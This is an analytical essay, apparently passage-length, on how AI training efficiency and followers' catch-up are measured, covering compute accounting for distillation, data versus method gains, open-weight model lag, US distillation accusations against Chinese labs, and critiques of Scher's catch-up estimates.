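They then asked how to spend a fixed amount of compute. With the usual approximations, the total is

total compute = 6 N_S D_S + a × 2 N_T D_S + b × 6 N_T D_T

where N stands for parameters, D for training tokens, S for the student and T for the teacher. The first term is the student's training, the second is the teacher's work in producing probabilities for the student's text, and the third is the teacher's own training. The numbers a and b, between 0 and 1, set how much of the teacher's work to charge. Even with b at zero, the charge can be substantial: a teacher ten times the student's size adds 3.3 times the student's own training compute through its outputs alone.

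If we don't count the teacher's compute, distillation gives a better student than ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which rises with the student's size. Above that amount, ordinary training does at least as well, because with enough text a model can learn everything its size allows without a teacher. If we count all the compute used to train the teacher and there is only one student, ordinary training always does better. Distillation is worthwhile when a teacher already exists or will have other uses, such as serving customers or teaching more students.

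As the teacher improves past a certain point, the student can no longer match its probabilities closely, and the student's loss gets worse. This capacity gap is one reason to doubt that distillation can transfer all the knowledge in the largest models to very small ones. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher matched its broad abilities.

Busbridge and colleagues measured only pretraining loss on web text, where training on more web text is a good substitute for learning from a teacher. Distillation may well save more for reasoning, where the alternative to training on a teacher's traces is often expensive reinforcement learning.

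### Charging the teacher to its students

Suppose a teacher takes 10^26 FLOP to train and a student matches it with 10^24. If only the student's training counts, the gain is 100×. (The student need not be a hundredth of the size: a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens also give a hundredth of the compute.) Now divide the teacher's training equally among n students, leaving out the cost of generating their data:

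gain = 10^26 / (10^24 + 10^26/n)

| Number of students | Compute charged to each (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01×10^26 | 0.99× |
| 10 | 1.1×10^25 | 9.1× |
| 100 | 2×10^24 | 50× |
| 1,000 | 1.1×10^24 | 91× |
| Teacher not charged | 10^24 | 100× |

When the teacher's training compute is divided among its students, there is no gain with only one student. With a hundred, each student's share equals the compute used to train that student, so the gain is half the maximum. Generating the data also takes compute, which lowers the maximum. If it added a quarter to the student's own compute, as it did for Phi-4, the maximum would fall from 100× to 80×.

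The bottom row, with data generation added, is correct for a company that can use an existing teacher. The top row is correct for a developer that has to build its own teacher and will use it only once.

Estimates of the compute saved by distillation can also omit the student's earlier training. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student once on R1's 4 billion tokens takes about 8×10^20 FLOP. Epoch AI puts R1's training at 4×10^24 FLOP, about 5,000 times as much. That ratio is not an efficiency gain, since it leaves out the Qwen model's own full pretraining run.

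There is no agreed rule for what compute to count, which *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) treats as an obstacle to regulating AI by compute. The EU's AI Act counts compute used to generate synthetic data, while the Biden administration's now-defunct executive order did not. Epoch AI's estimates include pretraining and post-training but leave out synthetic data. Catch-up rates that rely on those estimates, including Scher's, are therefore close to the bottom row of the table.

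### Can distillation move the frontier?

The simple argument that distillation cannot advance the frontier is that someone must first use another method to train a teacher that has the capability, and the leading developer has no better model to copy.

Students sometimes surpass their teachers, as Busbridge and colleagues found for pretraining loss in some of their experiments. This is only a minor exception, because their results also imply that such a student would do at least as well without a teacher if it had enough text and compute.

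Hinton and colleagues provide stronger evidence that distillation can improve on normal training. They trained ten speech models of the same design and averaged their predictions, which were correct for 61.1% of audio frames. A single student of that design, trained on the average, reached 60.8%, compared with 58.9% for normal training on the same data. But training the ten models and the student took the compute of at least eleven training runs, and training a single larger model might have been a better use of that compute.

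A developer can also distill a model that it has not released. Meta used a very large model, Behemoth, to teach the smaller Llama 4 models that it made public. Suppose an unreleased teacher is trained with 10^26 FLOP and a released student gets the same score with 10^25. If that score is a new public record, outsiders who count only the student's compute may credit the developer with a tenfold improvement in methods. The developer did advance the frontier, but it needed the teacher's 10^26 FLOP to do so.

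A student can outperform its teacher on tasks where a computer can check the answers. Suppose a teacher solves a hard problem in only 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 64 is 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%. The developer can then train the student only on the successful attempts, and the student may learn to solve such problems much more often than its teacher did. The teacher can even be an earlier version of the same model. The new information comes from the checks, which makes this a simple form of reinforcement learning. It works only for tasks with checkable answers that the teacher can solve at least occasionally.

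### Whether to count distilled models

Scher counts distilled models because followers will by default use existing models to write training data, supply probabilities or help with research. A rate that excluded distilled models would understate how quickly followers catch up. Scher sees no principled reason to exclude them, but concedes that followers cannot use every model. Anthropic, for example, reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

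Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because they were studying how much capability comes from the compute of a final training run, and many distilled models are smaller, cheaper versions of leading ones. If a chart counts only a distilled model's own compute, readers will credit the student's training method for capability that came from the teacher's compute.

The evidence on how much it matters whether distilled models are included is weak. Ho and colleagues found an efficiency gain of about 6× a year without distilled models and about 5× with them. Distillation could still contribute to catch-up, because their estimate follows models that were at the frontier of capability, and small distilled models seldom are. Adding distilled models also brought in another model family, Qwen2.5, which changed the slope that converts capability into compute. And some distilled models probably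 remained in the sample that was meant to exclude them. Epoch AI notes that other studies have also tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress, which is a reason to doubt that distillation explains most of it.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an online essay, gives distillation a larger role, though in the falling cost of running models rather than training them. As the largest models improve, the small models distilled from them also improve and reach quality thresholds that used to require a bigger model. If this also drives much of the catch-up in training compute, catch-up partly depends on a supply of better teachers. A small student usually falls somewhat short of its teacher, so it may reach a given threshold only once there is a teacher well above it. Followers also need permission to use the teacher, or a way to use it without permission.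 Epoch AI points out that leading companies could keep their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers. A catch-up rate measured while those models were available to everyone would then be too high to apply to later followers.

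## Better data, borrowed methods and the followers' lag

A developer with no stronger model to learn from can still match an old result with less compute than it originally took. It can train on better text, buy practice tasks for its model, copy published methods or hire people who know unpublished ones. It may attempt something only because a rival has already shown that it works. It can train its model for the tests that will be used to evaluate it. Each of these can produce a catch-up gain, but it advances the frontier only if the leader can do the same with its larger budget and build a more capable model than before.

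### Millidge's argument about data

Forecasters usually credit better algorithms with whatever progress the growth in compute doesn't explain. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that in recent years much of this remainder has come from data, and that forecasts should treat data as a third factor beside compute and algorithms.

The main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's newer Qwen3, which is far more capable despite an almost identical architecture and training setup. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are close to what benchmarks measure. Millidge thinks that reaching Qwen3's scores with text like Llama 2's would take orders of magnitude more compute, even if the supply of that text were unlimited.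 Llama 2 probably still retains more obscure web content, such as old forum posts, but benchmarks don't test for it.

Millidge also points to spending on Scale AI and Surge AI, which pay people to write and label training data. Each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI developers. Few changes in method seem to have had an effect comparable to that of better data. The biggest Millidge can name are reinforcement learning on answers a computer can check and mid-training (an extra stage on selected text, between pretraining and post-training), and both depend heavily on the right data.

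Millidge concedes that the case rests on experience in the field and is "theoretically just vibes". Qwen3's training set was also bigger than Llama 2's, so part of its advantage may come from more compute rather than greater efficiency. Millidge suggests a cleaner test that would train a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on both 2022 and 2025 data, using the same compute each time, to see whether the change in recipe or the change in data matters more.

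*Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes almost this experiment, on small models. The researchers chose one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. A recipe means the architecture, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, and settings such as the size of each adjustment. The models' losses weren't comparable because they had learned from different text, so the researchers scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

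| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Efficiency gain | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data only (OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb) | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Recipe only (GPT-2 to OLMo-2) | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× |

The result supports Millidge, since 2019 methods with 2025 data achieved most of the combined gain. However, the combined gain in the bottom row is oddly low. If the two gains multiplied, changing both would have given 44×. The experimenters found little interaction between data and recipe when they compared scores instead of compute, so noise in the tests or a bend in the scaling curve may explain the shortfall.

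Which data is better also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes computer code, legal opinions and medical papers, scored lower than models trained on the 2019 web pages, probably because the benchmarks consist of questions in ordinary English. The Pile models might have outscored the others on coding tests.

### Whether better data helps the leader

The experimenters suspect that their gains from better data would be smaller in larger models. Poor text uses up some of a small network's limited capacity, leaving less for better text, while a large network has enough capacity to learn from the good text even when much of the data is mediocre.

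Filtering also reduces the amount of text available for training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the web holds 100 trillion usable tokens and a strict filter keeps the best tenth. A follower can train on 5 trillion tokens of excellent text without repeating any. A leader that trains on 50 trillion would have to use the filtered text five times, and its model would learn less from each repetition. At some point the leader does better with a looser filter, even though the efficiency gain is smaller. This matters in practice because leading developers use up to 100 times as much text per parameter as would make the best use of training compute, so that their models are smaller and cheaper to run.

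The opposite may hold for recipes. The experimenters think newer recipes have been valuable mainly for making very large training runs possible, by preventing numerical breakdowns and memory shortages. Those problems hardly arise at 10^19 FLOP, so the experiment captures almost none of the benefit of solving them. The larger gain from data, 12.0× compared with 3.7× from recipes, is therefore good evidence about small models but weak evidence about the frontier.

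Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts much of Millidge's case but doubts that data explains everything. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10× a year, Epoch AI's best guess at the overall rate, the later model would have been a million times more efficient, and the two designs don't look different enough to account for that. Better data could explain the rest, but so could methods whose advantage grows with scale. If the gap between LSTMs and the Transformer kept widening up to 10^23 FLOP, it would exceed 20,000×, nearly all of it from the Transformer itself and from a better division of compute between network size and amount of text.

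That figure is a long extrapolation from measurements of loss on a fixed kind of text. Such measurements could hardly detect the effect of the targeted data Millidge has in mind, so the figure does not refute Millidge even if it is right. Epoch AI thinks data better explains why models improved in a recent year without much growth in training compute.

### Practice environments and expert answers

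Much of the data that developers now buy does not come from the web. For reinforcement learning, they buy environments in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score, such as working copies of Amazon, Airbnb or a computer's file system. They also pay doctors, scientists and other specialists to write questions and record how they reason about the answers.

A model can learn from reinforcement learning environments, as from other checkable tasks, without a stronger model to imitate, so leading developers can use them at their own scale. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic already spend billions on data, including environments. A follower that later buys similar environments gets a catch-up gain from the same source.

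Neither the catch-up rate nor the frontier rate includes spending on data. If a developer pays experts for examples that halve its training compute, it records a twofold efficiency gain, even if the examples cost more than the compute they saved. Millidge sees this expense as a reason to expect somewhat longer timelines, since a model that needs human experts to prepare detailed examples for every skill still lacks a general ability to learn.

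### Methods, staff and proof that something works

Followers often publish good methods too. DeepSeek developed a version of attention (the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others) that needs less memory, and a simpler procedure for reinforcement learning. The leaders can read about both. If such a method makes training three times more efficient for everybody, a leader with ten times the follower's compute keeps its tenfold advantage. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying does much to close the gap between companies, however much it contributes to overall progress.

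A small budget encourages risky ideas because a failed run costs less. But testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of it.

Researchers take unpublished methods with them when they change jobs. Some leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, and others leave small companies and universities for the leaders, who pay more. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Followers gain something from each person they hire, but the leaders probably gain more from these moves overall.

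Proof that something is possible is different because it can only help followers. Epoch AI compares it to the four-minute mile. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information about how it worked. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

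Knowing what worked for the leader mostly saves a follower experiments, which the catch-up rate leaves out because it counts only final training runs. It can also reduce the compute needed for the final run if the leader's first version was wasteful. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for o1 is 4×10^25 FLOP, ten times its estimate for DeepSeek-R1. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader continued to advance. Followers also still need to do their own research. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

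### Tuning to known tests

There is no sharp line between using targeted data and training for the test. A model trained on millions of problems resembling a mathematics exam gets better at mathematics, but it usually improves more on that exam. One way to estimate the difference is to compare scores on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can study, with scores on private ones.

*How far behind are open models?* compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. Open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind the best closed models on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. If tuning to the public benchmarks explains the whole difference, it made the lag look about four months shorter. But some of the difference may arise because the private and public benchmarks test different skills.

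The leader can tune its models as well, so tuning can inflate the frontier gain just as it inflates the catch-up gain.

### How far behind followers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent detailed estimate of the lag. It compares models from different years on a common scale, the Progress Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, the lag is the number of days between the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as high and the day the open-weight model's weights (the network's parameters) became public.

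| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December 2026 the lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. The leader by then was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the lag of open-weight models is not the same as the lag of Chinese models.

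These lag estimates are less exact than they look, because proprietary scores jump when a company releases a new model, and a difference of a few points can add or remove weeks of lag. Companies may also have reached the same scores privately long before, as Raschka notes, which would put followers further behind the true frontier.

The choice of test matters at least as much. Another capability index, revised in October 2026, shows a wider gap, with the open-weight leader at 47 points and the proprietary leader at 65. A report by Mozilla put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Estimates also differ on when the gap was smallest. *How far behind are open models?* places the minimum around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, but on Raschka's index R1 was further behind than Llama 3.1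 had been.

To infer an efficiency gain from a lag in days, we also need to know how much compute each developer used. If Moonshot used as much compute for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic did for Fable 5.1, it caught up in 64 days with no efficiency gain, but if it used a tenth as much, the gain was tenfold. Followers generally have far less compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI guesses that the lag has stayed fairly steady because the difference in compute has too.

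### The distillation accusations

American officials have a different explanation for how Chinese companies keep up. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, issued a joint advisory on what they call "industrial-scale" distillation of American models by Chinese developers. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of collecting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, in breach of the providers' terms. They call this the "core" of the companies' development strategy and say it made training a leading model much faster and cheaper. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

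American developers had made similar accusations. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Just Security. At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

The advisory's evidence is uneven. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 for its R1 and V3 models, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies also don't estimate how much training compute distillation saved, so one can't judge whether it was central or supplementary.

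The volume of data gives a rough idea of how much distillation could help. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. That is 25 times what DeepSeek needed to distill R1's reasoning into smaller models, so it is enough to improve post-training considerably. But it is less than 1% of the data in a 15-trillion-token pretraining run. A company that distilled on this scale would still have had to pretrain its own model and probably do large-scale reinforcement learning.

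China's foreign ministry dismissed the claims and credited "high-level technological self-reliance" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond. The commerce ministry replied that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

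Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, had already responded in July to an earlier charge that Kimi K3 was distilled from Claude Fable 5. Xian wrote that Fable 5 had been public for only 15 days when K3 launched, and joked that training a new model so quickly must be a world record. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quotes outside experts who objected that officials had offered no proof. Fable 5 had probably been public for longer than Xian said. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, puts the gap at 37 days, and Raschka's figures also imply that Fable 5 came out around 9 June. Five weeks is too short to pretrain a leading model, so Fable 5 cannot explain most of K3's training, but Moonshot may have had time to collect some of its outputs and use them at the end.

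Other analysts credit efficiency. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group argues in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that scarce chips pushed Chinese developers to find ways of computing attention with about a tenth of the work. He may well be right, but this could still leave much of the catch-up unexplained, because attention is only part of a model's computation, mattering most for long texts, and American companies can adopt the same methods. The article also reports that Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the price, but that figure concerns the cost of using a model, not training it.

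Reuters reviewed papers in which Chinese researchers describe distilling American models, which leaves little doubt that some distillation takes place (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in several languages. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Nobody has published a comparison of the same Chinese model trained with and without the American outputs, which would decide between these two views.

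### If the leaders slowed down

The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that heavy reliance on distillation leaves developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. ABC News reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, drew the stronger conclusion that Chinese companies "can never get ahead of us". His conclusion would follow only if those companies did nothing except distill.

How much progress the followers make on their own matters most if the leaders slow down. Some people want American AI companies to do so together, even without an agreement with China, to give safety research more time. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that today's lag is a poor guide to what would happen then. Part of the capability of Chinese models comes from domestic compute, talent and data. The rest comes from the United States,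 through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased environments, espionage, returning staff and help from American models in research. If the leaders slow down, some of what the followers borrow will also arrive more slowly.

The best models have lately gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a follower three months behind trails by about 3.5 points. Suppose the follower also gains 14 points a year, either entirely through its own work or with 6 points from its own work and 8 from copying the leaders.

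| | Follower's own efforts yield 14 points a year | Follower's own efforts yield 6 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders slow to 7 points a year | Follower draws level after 6 months | Follower stays behind |
| Leaders stop and withhold their models | Follower draws level after 3 months | Follower draws level after 7 months |

Both followers have the same lag today. If the leaders slow to half speed, the independent follower soon passes them, while the dependent one can follow closely but never gets ahead. If the leaders stop, even the dependent follower eventually passes them, advancing at 6 points a year.

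The two components are harder to separate in practice than the table suggests. A company that can no longer copy may put more effort into its own research, and the methods it borrowed keep working after it loses access to their source. Prominent American developers also borrow from China, building products on Chinese open models, according to Hsiao (2026) in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. The homegrown component may also grow. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to narrow the gap much within two or three years but considers the longer run uncertain, partly because China may catch up in making its own chips.

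tilmanr and Schaeffer pay particular attention to distillation among the American contributions because it plausibly matters a lot and companies can act on it. A crackdown on distillation could also show how much the followers depend on it. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind. But the United States is also tightening chip controls, so a longer lag could result from losing access to either distillation or chips.

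## Measuring catch-up directly

The simplest way to measure a catch-up rate is to choose a capability level, list the models that reached it in order of release, and keep only those that took less compute than every earlier one. A straight line fitted to these record-setting models has the form

log₁₀(training compute) = a − s × (release date in years)

and the catch-up rate is 10^s a year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first model to reach the level took 10^25 FLOP, a second took 4×10^24 half a year later, and a third took 10^24 after a full year. The fitted line falls by one order of magnitude a year, which is a rate of 10×. A fourth model that reached the level after nine months with 6×10^24 FLOP set no record, so it would not affect the line.

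### Scher's estimate

Scher's study for MIRI, published on 24 December 2025, applied this method to models released from March 2023 to September 2025. The compute figures came from Epoch AI's database, with a few corrections by Scher, and the main analysis kept only those that Epoch AI rates "confident" or "likely". The scores came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. Scher set thresholds at five-point intervals from 5 to 65 and fitted a separate line to the record-setting models at or above each one. These groups, or buckets, overlap, so a model that scores 47 is in every bucket up to 45.

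The last column below shows how far each rate moves when Scher leaves out one record-setting model at a time and recalculates.

| Score at least | Period covered | Record-setting models | Fall in compute per year | Range with one model left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 7 | 16× | 9× to 22× |
| 10 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 3 | 70× | 1.2× to 10 million× |
| 15 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 6 | 11× | 8× to 13× |
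| 20 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 8 | 8.6× | 7.8× to 33× |
| 25 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 7 | 210× | 50× to 320× |
| 30 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 5 | 17× | 14× to 26× |
| 35 | Jan – Sep 2025 | 5 | 26× | 21× to 9,500× |
| 40 | Jan – Sep 2025 | 6 | 16.5× | 8.5× to 17,000× |
| 45 | Feb – Sep 2025 | 6 | 30,000× | 3,300× to 210,000× |
| 50 | Aug – Sep 2025 | 2 | 2.1× | – |
| 55 | Aug – Sep 2025 | 2 | 11× | – |
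| 60 | Aug – Sep 2025 | 2 | 5.7× | – |

Only one model set a record at 65, so that bucket has no line. Scher gave subjective weights to the buckets up to 45 and no weight to the higher ones, which have at most two records each. The weighted mean of the slopes is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×. The median of all twelve slopes is 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or 16×.

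The gap between 60× and 16× comes largely from the 45-point bucket. Without the six models in that bucket, the weighted mean would be 1.39 orders of magnitude, or about 25×, which is less than half the headline figure. Averaging the yearly multiples instead of their logarithms would have been far worse, giving a weighted mean of about 3,600×.

Scher also varied the sample. The weighted mean was 55× and the median 70× when it included every model with a compute estimate, however rough, compared with 47× and 13× when it included only the "confident" estimates. Scher also considered earlier studies and settled on 20× a year for the recent past and the year ahead, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2× and 200×. Scher went below 60× partly because the price of running a model of given ability had been falling by only 5× to 10× a year, after accounting for the number of tokens per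 answer.

*The Closing Window* points out that governments that restrict training runs above a compute limit will have to keep lowering that limit as efficiency improves, and would have to lower it far faster if efficiency improves 60× a year rather than 10×.

### Two Qwen models

As a sanity check, Scher compared two Alibaba models released about 7.5 months apart and calculated their training compute by hand. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which has 72 billion parameters, on 18 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, plus 10% for post-training, that comes to 8.6×10^24 FLOP. The newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took about 7.8×10^23 FLOP, an eleventh as much, and scored higher in its reasoning mode.

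At 57× a year, compute needs should fall elevenfold in 7.1 months. Between these two models they fell elevenfold in 7.5 months, or about 47× a year, so the pair fits the trend. The rate for only matching the older model might be higher, since the newer one is more capable. The two were about equally capable before post-training, which suggests that reasoning training explains the newer model's lead but not its elevenfold saving in compute.

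This check is weaker than it looks, though. Scher chose these models partly because both used close to the least compute for their capability when they were released, so the comparison only adds another short segment of the same kind of trend line. The newer model also wrote about 60 million tokens to answer the index's questions, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Scher estimates that this cost $38, compared with $3.40 for the older model.

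### The same method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*

Ho and colleagues had already tried nearly the same thing in an appendix, using their own capability scale. They grouped models into bands 0.3 points wide, a little over half a year's progress at the frontier. In each band, they started from the first model with a compute estimate and fitted a line if at least three models set records. Across the ten bands, the fitted annual fall in compute ranged from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×.

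The two highest rates, 400× and 300× a year, come from the bands 1.2–1.5 and 1.3–1.6. These bands overlap by two-thirds, so they probably include many of the same models and shouldn't count as independent evidence of rapid progress. The two highest-scoring bands, which reach up to 2.4 points, gave only 2× a year. Scher's buckets have no upper limit, so a model trained with little compute can set a record in a bucket far below its score.

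Ho and colleagues also measured the rise in capability at fixed compute. They grouped models trained with similar amounts of compute, within a factor of about 1.4 either way. The best score in each group rose by 0.1 to 1.6 points a year, with a median of 0.4. At their estimated slope of 0.168, a rise of 0.4 points is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 11, close to the factor of 10 from measuring compute at fixed capability.

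They call the direct method "quite unreliable" and prefer their regression, partly because they had so little data. Scher found this unconvincing because the regression takes its slope from only twelve models in three Llama families, fewer than the appendix uses. His reply is fair about sample size, but it doesn't address the more serious worry that one method applied to one data set can produce rates from 2× to 400×.

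### When the first model wastes compute

The first model in Scher's 45-point bucket is Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same threshold with perhaps a tenth of the compute. Scher acknowledges that, as with Grok 4 and GPT-5, the earlier model used compute inefficiently.

The size of the resulting error depends on how long the line is. Suppose the first model used w times as much compute as good methods of its day needed, and the last model, T years later, wasted nothing. Then, comparing only those two,

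measured rate = true rate × w^(1/T)

If w is 10, the measured rate is 2.7 times too high over 28 months, 10 times too high over one year, and 100 times too high over six months. Fitting a line to several models reduces the error but does not remove it.

Leaving out Grok 3 still gives a rate of about 3,300× for this bucket. Using only the "confident" compute estimates also removes Grok 3, and the bucket then starts in July 2025 with three record-setting models in two months. The rate becomes 19,400× a year, although the fitted line falls only about fivefold over those two months. A fivefold difference could easily come from one developer being more efficient than another or from an error in a compute estimate. Epoch AI treats such figures as outliers and looks at the median instead, but finds that they make the approach less trustworthy.

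Errors in compute estimates tend to push the rate up. Underestimating a later model's compute can create a false record, while a later model whose compute is overestimated sets no record and drops out of the calculation. An early version of Scher's analysis gave 200× a year because the database listed far too little compute for a couple of models.

The 20-point bucket seems the most trustworthy. It covers 28 months and has eight record-setting models, more than any other. It also starts with GPT-4, which scored 21.5, just above the threshold. GPT-4 also starts the 5-, 10- and 15-point buckets, but only because weaker models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo had no compute estimate, so it may have used much more compute than those scores required. The 20-point bucket gives 8.6× a year, close to Ho and colleagues' median and well below 60×. Catch-up may have been faster at higher scores, but the lines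 there are much shorter.

### Objections and replies

One reader argued in the comments that the result was driven by Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which had a reputation for making up for inefficient training with a lot of compute. The reader suggested separate rates for catching up with Meta or xAI and with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The reader withdrew the claim, but noted that this was still a sizeable change for two models and that the median was the better figure.

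Scher concluded from the leave-one-out test that outliers were not the main reason for the high rates. The table supports this for the lower end of the range, because removing a model seldom brings a rate down to near 3× a year. But removing a single model can change the rate at 10, 35 or 40 points by a factor of hundreds or more. The test is therefore better evidence against slow catch-up than for any particular rate.

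The sample also lacks some leading proprietary models because nobody had a good estimate of their compute. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first to reach Grok 3's level and may have used less compute. If so, the 45-point line would have started lower and been less steep. Scher accepted this. The reader thought, however, such omissions would more often make catch-up look slower than it was.

Other objections concern what the scores measure. Later models are more likely to have trained on material resembling the tests, or on the questions themselves, and Scher agreed that this matters. EXAONE 4.0, a model from the South Korean company LG with only 1.2 billion parameters, holds one of the records in the 25-point bucket. It outscored GPT-4 on this index, but it is hard to believe that it is more capable in general. The index also included tests of tool use, which few developers trained for in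 2023, so it may understate how capable older models were at the tasks people used them for at the time.

The reader also objected that later models are more likely to use reasoning, which makes them more expensive to run. Scher tested reasoning models at their highest setting, and first replied that reasoning training is algorithmic progress just as the Transformer was. The reader's point was that training compute is no longer a good proxy for the total cost of getting a result, as it was before reasoning models. Scher thinks running costs usually matter little for dangerous uses, citing a study in which a model produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The reader answered that they do matter for the hardest economically valuable tasks. Both are right, but about different questions. A government worried that a criminal group could train a dangerous model can mostly ignore a few dollars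 per attack, while a company choosing between two models has to consider a tenfold difference in running costs.

Scher's compute figures also mostly exclude post-training, which Scher believed was less than 10% of pretraining compute for the great majority of the models. Excluding it becomes harder to justify as post-training grows. The July 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 50, ten points more than the April version with the same architecture, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). If the improvement came from further post-training, as seems likely, counting only pretraining compute would show a ten-point gain with no increase in compute.

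Despite these disagreements, the two ended up with similar views. The reader agreed that 3× a year was too low for catch-up, and Scher had never claimed that the method could establish a particular number.

### The forecast for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, took an estimated 3.8×10^24 FLOP to train and scored 65.9 in Scher's data. Scher predicted that, a year later, the least compute needed to train a model that scores 65 would be about 1.9×10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much. A reader predicted 3×10^23 FLOP, a 12.7-fold reduction.

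| | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9×10^23 | 1.9×10^22 to 1.9×10^24 |
| Reader | 3×10^23 | 6×10^22 to 10^24 |

The forecasts can't be scored as written because the index changed. Artificial Analysis soon replaced three older tests with harder ones, and the top score fell from 73 to 50, as The Decoder reported. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis gave more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On 6 August, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). No model had reached 65 on the revised index, though a cheap open model could have reached that score before the changes.

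Version 5.0 differs even more. Only two of the nine tests listed in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* are closely related to any of the original ten. Raschka (2026) includes index scores in an online gallery of model designs, but found version 5.0 totals for only 15 of its 110 models. Raschka also warns that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

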